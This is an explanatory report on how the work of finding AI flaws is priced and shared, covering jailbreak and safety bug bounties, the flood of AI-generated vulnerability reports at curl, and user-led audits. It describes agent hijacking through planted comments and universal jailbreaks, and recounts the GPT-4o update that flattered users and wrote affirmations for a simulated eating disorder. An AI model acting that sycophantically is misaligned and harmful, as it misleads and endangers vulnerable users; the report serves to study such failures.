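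People who come across failures in ordinary use need smaller rewards than professionals who search for them. Suppose a nurse notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug and needs three hours, worth $150, to document it. A $250 reward is enough if the nurse has at least a 60% chance of receiving it. Raising the reward to $2,500 would not make the nurse run into more failures. Now suppose a professional is considering a 200-hour search for a universal jailbreak, with a 20% chance of success. At the same hourly rate, the search would take $10,000 worth of time, so the professional would need a reward of $50,000.

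A developer that offers only large prizes for difficult jailbreaks will mostly attract professional testers. To hear from a nurse who notices a failure, it needs a form that is easy to find and a small, reliable payment.

### What AI developers pay for now

OpenAI runs three bounty programs. Its security bounty covers conventional flaws in products such as ChatGPT. In November 2026 the company more than quadrupled the typical rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). An ordinary critical flaw in a core product can earn up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. Hunters get bonuses for clear, reliable reports and for continued participation. OpenAI will also set aside bonus money for testing newly launched features, where hunters are most likely to find flaws.

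The second program is for safety problems that may not count as security flaws. OpenAI announced it in March 2026 in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*. It covers agents that outsiders can hijack or that otherwise act harmfully, leaks of the company's secrets, and ways around its account controls. It excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

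OpenAI runs a private bounty program for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. In July 2026, it doubled the reward for such a jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). To qualify, the jailbreak must get the model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions.

Anthropic has a similar program with rewards of up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), a June post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the same post, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of harmful actions by its AI products, leaks of users' data and theft of its models, but nothing for jailbreaks or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

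| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
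| Anthropic, biology | New universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants or invited researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, leaked user data, stolen models | $20,000 | Public |

Anthropic raised its maximum bounty for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Anthropic was the only one with a bounty for universal jailbreaks. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for any flaws in their models.

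A higher bounty makes sense only after a developer has dealt with the cheap jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could break one model for $58. A $50,000 bounty on that model would mostly pay for information the developer could get by running known attacks itself. For the models that FAR.AI could not break, a large bounty could attract searches that nobody would otherwise make.

The entry rules reduce the number of people searching, which can raise the expected payment for those admitted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 only to the first person or team with a universal jailbreak that passed all ten questions. If 20 equally skilled teams had entered, with a 50% chance that any of them would succeed, each could have expected $625, enough for about 12 hours of one person's work. With five teams and the same overall chance, each could have expected $2,500.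 But Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that the overall chance would fall, because a smaller group has a narrower range of skills.

Developers have good reasons to keep working jailbreaks for biological weapons secret and to check who is looking for them. Those reasons are weaker for ordinary security flaws once they are fixed. OpenAI's security bounty barred hunters from disclosing any findings when it began in 2023, according to the South African technology site htxt. The company's newer safety bounty follows the security program's rules with some additions, SecurityWeek reports. Barring disclosure also keeps other developers from learning about the findings.

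### Six rewards and a $250 average

Advertised maximums are a poor guide to what hunters usually earn, as Guan's small payments showed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's safety bounty had paid only six rewards by June 2026, and the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum.

A few days after the program's public launch, the technology journalist Tom Quinn found that its page listed two rewards, with an average of $500. This supports the figures above, since the count could easily have risen to six by June. The average for those three months equaled the minimum reward, so every reward in that period was the minimum. If the first two rewards came to $1,000 and the next four were $250 each, OpenAI had spent about $2,000 in total, enough for 40 hours of work at $50 an hour. At the time of Quinn's report, the security bounty had paid 417 rewards,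 with a listed average of $590.95.

The post makes the safety program look slower than it was by giving July 2025 as the starting date. OpenAI didn't open the program to the public until March 2026. The two early rewards suggest that some testing came before the launch, but most bounty hunters had been able to take part for only about three months.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says OpenAI most likely paid few rewards because its systems were already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that few people knew about the program or that OpenAI rejected reports to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects. The post recommends that developers publish examples of both, which would also help bounty hunters avoid wasting time on flaws that don't qualify.

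The post also objects to OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking attack succeed at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, so the post's argument that a terrorist needs only one successful jailbreak doesn't apply. But a low success rate can be dangerous when many people use a product. If 10,000 agents encountered the same malicious text and it worked on 5% of them, 500 users could lose private data. A developer could accept a report of such a flaw if the hunter showed the success rate over a few hundred attempts, and pay according to the number of people at risk.

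### Companies that don't ask for reports

Most companies that sell AI products are much smaller than OpenAI or Google. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the public reporting policies of 264 AI vendors, from developers of leading models to companies that build applications or data tools. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, and 16% had a formal reporting policy but offered no money.

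Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI issues in their policies, though almost half of the companies that supply models did. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor had repaired AI flaws that its policy didn't mention. But a hunter who doesn't know whether a report will qualify has to assume a lower chance of payment.

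The policies that did mention AI were most likely to accept flaws that resembled conventional security problems. The table shows how many policies explicitly included or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers or other means | 9 | 1 |
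| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies were more willing to pay for information about theft of their models than about false or harmful answers to their users. Theft of a model costs its developer money directly, while bad advice usually harms the user.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents from a public database involving vendors in their study. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents embarrassing chatbot answers relative to break-ins that get little publicity. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that bounties miss many of the failures people experience.

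Companies that paid for AI flaws seldom paid less for them than for other flaws. Of the 33 programs that published their rewards, 20 used the same scale for both, nine generally paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. The study covers policies up to August 2025, before OpenAI introduced its paid safety program.

### Why bad advice is hard to price

An attack that steals a password is a definite finding that a bounty program can pay for. A reviewer can check that the attack works, engineers can fix the flaw, and the company can refuse to pay for the same flaw again. With bias, flattery and bad advice, there is no such clear point at which the work is finished.

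People first have to agree that there is a flaw. If a model calls a weak business plan "promising", one reviewer may see flattery and another ordinary politeness. Even when everyone agrees that an answer is bad, a single example doesn't show how often the model gives answers like it.

Measuring a model's tendency takes many examples. Suppose a model recommends 70% of loan applicants from one group and 66% of equally qualified applicants from another. A tester would need about 2,100 cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 3 to 10 cents a case, running the model would cost only $126 to $420. It would be much harder to agree on which applicants are equally qualified and how large a difference should count as a flaw.

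A reviewer who sees only one report can also easily underestimate the damage. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains bad advice that costs the user $500. The reviewer might consider $250 a generous reward, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 1,000 such cases and $500,000 of harm daily.

If a developer paid $250 each for 500 different examples of flattering answers, it would spend $125,000 and might learn little more than it had from the first ten. Bounty hunters could also keep producing examples indefinitely, adding to the many weak reports that already burden reviewers. But if the developer paid only the first person, others would have no financial reason to show that the problem extends to other languages or subjects.

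Developers give several reasons for excluding such flaws. In the policies Piao and colleagues studied, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected of an AI model, and five said nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google said that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. OpenAI argued in 2023 that model safety issues are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

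These are reasonable grounds for not paying for every rude answer. Google's point about the user's own session doesn't hold when the answer helps that user harm someone else. OpenAI's point explains why a conventional bounty is a poor fit, but a flaw that is hard to repair can still be worth knowing about, because the developer could warn users, restrict the model in a particular field or delay its release. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that they can price at least one kind of model behavior, because a universal jailbreak either passes their fixed set of questions or doesn't.

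A bounty for bad advice could work similarly if it paid for a measured error rate instead of a single bad answer. Suppose a developer promises that its model will give dangerous drug advice in at most one in 1,000 realistic conversations. A hunter could submit a set of questions showing a rate of ten in 1,000 for patients with kidney disease. A second tester would then write new questions on the same subject to check that the hunter hadn't just collected the model's worst answers. If the new questions also produced a high rate, the reward could depend on how serious the errors were and how many patients might receive the bad advice.

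Such bounties would need a standard for each subject, and few exist. The travel company Skyscanner has taken a small step by giving hunters a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Developers who set their own standards could make them so lenient that they would never have to pay. For drug advice, a pooled fund could ask doctors and patients to set the standard.

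## Who should pay for checking the reports?

A company that offers a bounty also has to pay people to check the reports it receives. AI has made checking harder, because a language model can write a long, technical report within minutes, whether or not the flaw it describes is real, and a skilled person needs much longer to find out.

Suppose a hypothetical company receives 1,000 reports, 2% of them valid, and its staff take 45 minutes to check each one. They spend 750 hours confirming 20 flaws, or 37.5 hours per flaw. At $50 an hour, checking costs $1,875 per confirmed flaw, before repairs.

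The sender's costs are much lower. If a report costs $1 to produce with AI and a valid one earns $500, each report brings in $10 on average. Sending guesses stays profitable until fewer than one in 500 is valid, and at that point the staff would spend 375 hours for every flaw they confirm.

The table varies the share of valid reports and assumes that each repair takes four hours.

| Share valid (all numbers invented) | Valid flaws | Checking hours per valid flaw | Repair hours | Total hours |
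|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 37.5 | 80 | 830 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 200 | 950 |
| 15% | 150 | 5 | 600 | 1,350 |
| 50% | 500 | 1.5 | 2,000 | 2,750 |

As reports get better, each flaw takes less work to confirm, but the total work grows because true reports lead to repairs. Filtering out false reports is little help to a team with 500 real flaws to fix.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

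### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. It is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse its code. A small team, many of them volunteers, maintains it.

The curl project began paying bounties in 2019, and by July 2025 it had spent a little over $90,000 on 81 genuine flaws, about $1,100 each. Only about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), where "slop" means low-quality AI output. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, and some of them had only three hours a week for curl. That works out at 30 to 240 hours per genuine flaw. At $50 an hour, even 30 hours would cost $1,500, more than the average bounty.

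Stenberg ended curl's bounty on February 1, 2026. In a talk covered by LWN, Stenberg argued that the top reward of $10,000 had tempted people to send guesses. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that disproving them took "a serious mental toll". When curl went back to accepting reports through HackerOne in March, without rewards, the false ones had almost stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the share of confirmed flaws rose to 15% or 16% while the number of reports doubled.

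Ending the bounty may not have caused the improvement. People from 27 other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and AI models were getting much better at finding flaws at the time. False reports also remain a problem elsewhere. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for other companies, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. A Linux Foundation survey found that slop is worst for large open-source projects, whose maintainers rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

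### Too many true reports

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each, the team had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) said he was working more than ever and worried about the other maintainers. Security messages to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to 70, according to Poireault (2026) in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

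In July, curl accepted no reports. Stenberg called the month a success, and no emergency occurred. But in September, an Anthropic researcher reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer under rare conditions. The team confirmed it within hours. If the report had arrived in early July, it might have waited for weeks.

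Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that more people can help check and fix them, although attackers can read the reports too. Ten days later, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had joined voluntarily, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one message. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 11% of the reports were valid if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if ordinary bugs count too.

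Anthropic pays part of the checking cost for its larger search of open-source software. It has hired six security firms to reproduce findings, judge their severity and write reports. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, according to Anthropic (2026). That percentage includes bugs that maintainers already knew about or would not fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, some of them at the maintainers' request.

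Repairs have not kept up with reports. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). By November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The number without a known patch had roughly tripled to 4,458, though maintainers had received some of these reports only recently. Anthropic had also sent many duplicates of its own findings, which it removed from its totals in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

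### What AI companies have paid for

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to two open-source security programs at the Linux Foundation (2026). The grants cover checking and repair. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said grants alone would not solve the problem.

OpenAI has also provided skilled labor. Under its Patch the Planet initiative, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review every AI finding by hand, remove duplicates and write patches before a maintainer sees anything, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). In the first week they proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar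 pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

The largest of these sums is $35 million from Anthropic, announced in August for patching, automated scanning and new defenses. It consists of credits for using Claude, although Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Credits can help maintainers work faster, but maintainers still need to be paid for their time.

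If each of the 4,458 reports without a known patch needed ten hours of work at $50 an hour, the total cost would be about $2.2 million. The companies could easily afford that. It is harder to get enough working hours, because few people know each project's code. The businesses that depend on the software could help by paying maintainers regularly, but they have little reason to do so if others will. During its July pause, curl still served customers with paid support contracts, and no new companies signed up.

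Rewards for finding flaws can make the imbalance worse. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies have funded since 2012, spent 80% of its payouts on discoveries and 20% on repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the program has stopped accepting submissions because AI upset the balance between discovery and repair.

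### OpenAI's plan for critical flaws

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for handling the most serious flaws that AI finds in other people's software. The proposal followed a two-month effort to repair two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, had found both independently.

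*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes five stages of handling a flaw. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and test a patch, partly by using AI to look for ways around it. They then give affected organizations time to prepare, bring in governments, and warn a wider group of companies. After releasing the patch, they help people install it. Maintainers decide who hears early, based on each organization's role in protecting users, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret. OpenAI has asked for advice on how long the secrecy should last.

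This process shares the repair work among many organizations, which makes sense for a flaw that affects most of the world's websites. But it begins only after someone has recognized a report as critical, so maintainers still have to find that report among all the others.

### Ways to divide the cost

From July 27, 2026, GitHub limited entry by cutting the rewards in its public bounty program by at least half and creating a permanent program for invited researchers, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The new rates come from GitHub (2026).

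| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers can qualify for an invitation with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they build one. If 15% of a newcomer's reports are valid, four reports give a 48% chance of at least one valid report, and if 5% are valid, the chance is 19%. A newcomer who already has a valid, serious finding can therefore succeed within that limit, but one who learns by making mistakes may not.

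A stricter limit would lose more reports, because most people who report flaws to curl have never reported one there before. Reputation also does little to stop people who send junk, because they can open new accounts. Limiting how many unchecked reports each account may have at once would slow these people down without excluding anyone's first report.

A deposit that senders lose when a report is invalid would make bad guesses expensive. In the example above, the sender gains an average of $9 per report after the $1 cost of writing it. A $20 deposit would turn that into an average loss of $10.60, while a hunter who is right half the time would still gain an average of $239 per report. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for handling the money.

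Deposits would shut out people who can't easily pay online, and many who expect no reward. With a $20 deposit, a nurse who is 60% sure of having found a flaw would lose $8 on average by reporting it. Refunding only confirmed vulnerabilities would also penalize people who report other real bugs. If curl had done this with a $20 deposit on each of Anthropic's 45 findings, it would have kept $800, mostly for reports of real bugs. A fairer rule would refund the deposit for any report that leads to a repair or that the sender had good reason to make.

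Automated triage spares senders this expense. Suppose software rejects 90% of the 980 false reports in the first example and one of the 20 valid ones. The staff then have 117 reports to check, which takes 88 hours instead of 750. The rejected valid report could be the most important, because software trained on past reports may reject a flaw unlike any in them. If the staff spent two minutes on each rejected report, they would need another 29 hours and might find the valid one.

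Receivers can also ask senders to do more work. GitHub requires a working demonstration of the attack, and Stenberg asks for a demonstration and a patch. Requiring a demonstration is reasonable for software, since AI can now often build one from a prompt or two. A tested patch is much harder to produce. Anthropic supplied patches for many of its curl findings, but most of the repairs still took human effort. Strictly requiring patches would exclude people who can recognize a dangerous failure but can't write code.

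Another option is to charge the company whose AI found the flaw. The company profits from selling the search, so having to pay for checking would discourage it from flooding maintainers with findings. This works for a company's own scanning campaigns, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this. Applying the charge to reports from their customers would be much harder, and a developer whose model anyone can download may earn nothing from its use. An AI company would also have a conflict of interest if its model found flaws in a competitor's model.

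A shared triage center would help most with duplicates and transferable flaws. In the invented ledger, each of four developers spends $1,000 on triage. If $700 of each developer's spending goes to confirming the jailbreak and judging its severity, a center could do that work once and reduce the total from $4,000 to $1,900. The US government's Gold Eagle program, launched in July 2026, is meant to provide such a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A center need not exclude anyone, but its mistakes would affect every recipient, so finders should be able to appeal its decisions or contact a developer directly.

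### Flaws that appear only some of the time

A good demonstration of a software flaw usually works every time, but attacks on AI models often don't. OpenAI therefore requires a reported hijacking attack to work at least half the time.

Such a rule makes checking quick. If an attack works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. Rarer attacks take more attempts. For a 95% chance, a reviewer needs 59 attempts if the attack works 5% of the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time. But a computer can run those attempts, and even at $1 each, 299 would cost less than six hours of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour.

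Judging the results can cost more than producing them. If a person needs a minute to decide whether each answer contains bad medical advice, 299 answers take five hours. But software can often detect whether a hijacked agent sent a planted password to the attacker. OpenAI applies the threshold to agent hijacking, where it therefore saves the least.

Applying the threshold fairly isn't easy either. An attack that works half the time has a 41% chance of succeeding in fewer than 10 of 20 attempts, so the reviewer would often reject it by bad luck. OpenAI could instead ask for a log of all attempts, including failures. If a finder reports a 5% success rate, the reviewer could run 100 attempts. If the report were accurate, there would be a 0.6% chance that all of them failed.

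Failure to reproduce a reported flaw is weaker evidence against the report for an AI system than for ordinary software, because the developer may have changed the model since the finder tested it. GitHub could not reproduce Guan's attack at first but later paid for the report. Developers could help by letting reviewers test the exact version named in the report.

Rules about which reports are in scope save even more checking, but they can exclude real dangers. GitHub now treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility when the user chose to give the harmful text to an AI tool. Guan's attack used comments that strangers could add to a project. It is debatable whether someone who sets an agent to review that project has chosen to trust those comments.

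Duplicate reports are harder to recognize for AI models than for other software, since two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness. Software researchers use public CVE numbers to identify known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and false statements by models. Outsiders also usually can't supply a tested fix, because they can't retrain the model.

The recipients of reports also differ in what they can afford. Checking the 1,000 reports in the first example would cost $37,500, which a large AI developer can treat as an ordinary cost of selling its product. It therefore has much less excuse than curl's volunteers for turning newcomers away. Small deployers and volunteers who release free models are closer to curl's position. A shared center, funded by the larger companies, could check reports for them.

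## What part of the search should fall on users and on businesses that deploy AI?

Users mostly run into failures by accident, while doing homework or writing to a landlord, whereas evaluators and bounty hunters look for them on purpose. Usually nobody pays users for noticing. Users still find failures that professionals miss, because they use AI in settings and over periods that no test covers.

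A developer can test whether its model answers drug questions correctly in Polish, but it is much less likely to test what happens when a nurse in Gdańsk pastes in notes full of one hospital's abbreviations. Long use is also hard to simulate in tests. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. Thousands of short test conversations would not reveal this, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, or their family, might notice the change.

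Deployers can also see what happens after the conversation ends. A tutoring company can compare its lessons with pupils' exam results, while the developer of the underlying model sees at most the text of the lessons.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

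OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update on the strength of the favorable results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

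By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a very large number of them to the faulty version.

Users found this failure, but other users had missed it during the trial. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse. A developer therefore can't rely on ratings to find flaws, even if it collects many of them. Users need a way to report what is wrong with an answer, even one they liked.

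The case is also weaker evidence for relying on users than it may seem, because OpenAI could have avoided exposing them to the problem. Its own testers had a warning before release, and a test for sycophancy would have taken little effort compared with the harm a bad update could do.

### Audits led by users

Research on this kind of discovery goes back to *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* by Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021). They used the term to describe ordinary users noticing harmful behavior in an automated system, comparing experiences and testing their suspicions together. After studying several real cases, they argued that users can find problems that formal audits miss, even without knowing how the system works.

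In one well-known example, from September 2020, Twitter users posted pictures containing a Black face and a white face, and saw that the site's cropping software often kept the white one in the preview. Twitter said it had checked for racial and gender bias before release and found none. Its larger analysis, published in 2021, found that the software departed from equal treatment by 4% in favor of white people and 8% in favor of women. The users' pictures gave Twitter a reason to test the software again, although they did not show how large the bias was.

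Researchers have since tried to make such audits more systematic. *End-User Audits* (Lam et al., 2022) presents a tool that helps people without technical training examine software that rates how toxic online comments are. A person labels a few comments, and the tool predicts how that person would label the rest and shows where the software's ratings differ. The 17 participants found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention, such as the software flagging slurs that the groups they targeted have reclaimed.

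The developer also has to be able to use what people find. *WeAudit* (2025), by Deng and colleagues, tested a system that guides users through comparing the outputs of generative AI, discussing them with others and writing a report. The researchers ran a three-week study with users, then interviewed people who build such products to get their views on the reports. The guidance helped users notice possible harms and describe them in a form the product teams could act on.

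These studies were small and gave tools to recruited participants, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would report a failure. The famous cases have a different bias, because nobody writes about failures that users never noticed.

### What users pay

Users who discover a failure are harmed before anyone can learn from it. They also spend time recognizing the bad answer, keeping a copy, finding the right form and explaining the problem. The developer gets this work free and can use it to improve a product it sells.

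Many of the people harmed aren't customers. For example, an employer may use AI to sort job applications, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the software misread a foreign diploma. The applicant has no account and can't run the application through the software again. The employer could investigate, but may see no reason to if it is satisfied with the people it hired.

People can report only the failures they recognize, which distorts what a developer learns from complaints. Suppose 1,000 pharmacists and 1,000 patients receive the same wrong advice about a dose. If 90% of the pharmacists and 5% of the patients recognize the error, and a tenth of those report it, the developer will get 90 reports from pharmacists and five from patients. It might conclude that the failure mainly affects pharmacists, when the patients are in much more danger.

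Users' own experience also affects which failures they recognize. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people look for harmful behavior in software. What participants searched for and how they interpreted the results depended heavily on the forms of social bias they had encountered in their own lives. A developer that hears mostly from one group will therefore hear mostly about that group's problems, so it needs to pay testers who resemble the people it doesn't hear from.

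### Making discovery through use acceptable

Users will inevitably find some flaws, but that doesn't justify leaving them to find flaws that an inexpensive test would have caught. For flaws that such tests would miss, a developer can reduce the burden on users and pay for part of it.

Users should at least know when a product has changed. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. Notice helps people connect a strange answer with a recent change. But notice alone is weak protection, because few people read release notes, and someone whose school or employer chose the product can't easily decline to use it.

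Gradual release limits how many people a flaw can harm. Suppose an update to a service with 500 million weekly users seriously harms one user in 100,000 during its first week. A full release would harm 5,000 people, and a release to 1% of users would harm 50. But if only one victim in 50 reports the harm, the smaller release produces a single report, which the developer could easily dismiss. If reporting were easy enough that one victim in five did it, the same release would produce ten reports. Gradual release therefore depends on easy reporting. For instance, a button beside each answer could send the conversation, with the user's permission, without asking for a technical explanation.

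OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers have agreed to the risk, which makes this fairer than an unannounced trial. But they may be unusually enthusiastic or skilled, so their experience could be a poor guide to how an update would affect a lonely teenager or someone with poor reading skills. A developer could recruit and pay people from such groups, with stronger protection for children.

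A small payment is enough for people who stumble on a flaw, as it is for those who find software bugs by chance and claim a bounty, but people the flaw has injured need much more. Since the 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines through a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and claimants don't have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. The reasoning is that a few people suffer harm from a program that benefits everyone. Developers could finance a similar fund for injuries that reveal new flaws. It would be harder to run than the vaccine fund, because officials would have to decide whether a conversation caused a suicide or ruined a business.

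Monitoring can find failures that users don't recognize, and developers should pay for it because they profit from the service and can see patterns across many users. Privacy is the main obstacle. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one solution. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and the system then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. Staff see the groups instead of the conversations, and the system hides groups with too few users.

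Hiding small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it can hide rare failures. If the system showed only groups of at least 1,000 users, a flaw that affected one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million users would stay hidden, because it would affect only 500 people. Voluntary reports are therefore still necessary.

### Dividing the work on a tutoring product

Suppose a company buys access to a developer's model, builds a mathematics tutor for 12-year-olds in Poland and sells it to schools. The table shows three invented failures and how the parties might divide the search.

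| Failure | Who can notice it most easily | Who should pay to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts a wrong answer when a pupil insists on it | The developer | The developer |
| The tutor teaches a method that the pupils' exam doesn't allow | Teachers working for the tutoring company | The tutoring company |
| Pupils do well with the tutor and then fail without it | Schools | The tutoring company, which should pay schools for the extra work |

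The developer should search for the first failure because it would appear in many other products. If 300 companies using the model each spent $10,000 testing for it, they would spend $3 million on work that the developer could do once. The second failure exists only in this product, and the developer can't be expected to know the rules of every country's exams.

The third takes months to appear, and a single school may not recognize it. A school can also miss other failures because it reviews too few lessons. If each school reviews 20 lessons a week and 1% of lessons contain a certain error, a school will see it about once every five weeks and may take it for an oddity. Fifty schools together will see it ten times a week. The tutoring company is the natural choice to collect these observations because it has a contract with every school.

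The pupils can do little of this work because they are still learning the subject and often can't tell a wrong explanation from a right one. They also didn't choose the product. The company should pay teachers to read a sample of lessons, with pupils' names removed, instead of waiting for complaints.

The company also needs help from the developer. A contract could require the developer to announce changes to the model, keep the old version available for some weeks and provide free use of the new one for testing. In return, the company would report any failure that also appeared in the original model. A small company would find it hard to negotiate such terms, so the standard contract should include them.

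European law already gives some of these duties to deployers. Under the AI Act, the tutoring company is the provider and the school is the deployer. The act treats software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results guide a pupil's later lessons. An AI tutor that marks work and chooses the next lesson would probably count as high-risk, while one that only answers questions might not.

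Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. These duties and the provider's own reporting duties begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as education.

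This is a reasonable division for failures that a school can see. The school watches for them and reports them, and the tutoring company that sold the product does most of the technical work. But the developer may not receive the school's report unless its contract with the tutoring company requires the company to pass it on.

### When testing harms bystanders

Users and businesses that deploy AI at least get a product in return for taking on some of the risk. But in July 2026, AI tests imposed costs on people who had no part in the tests.

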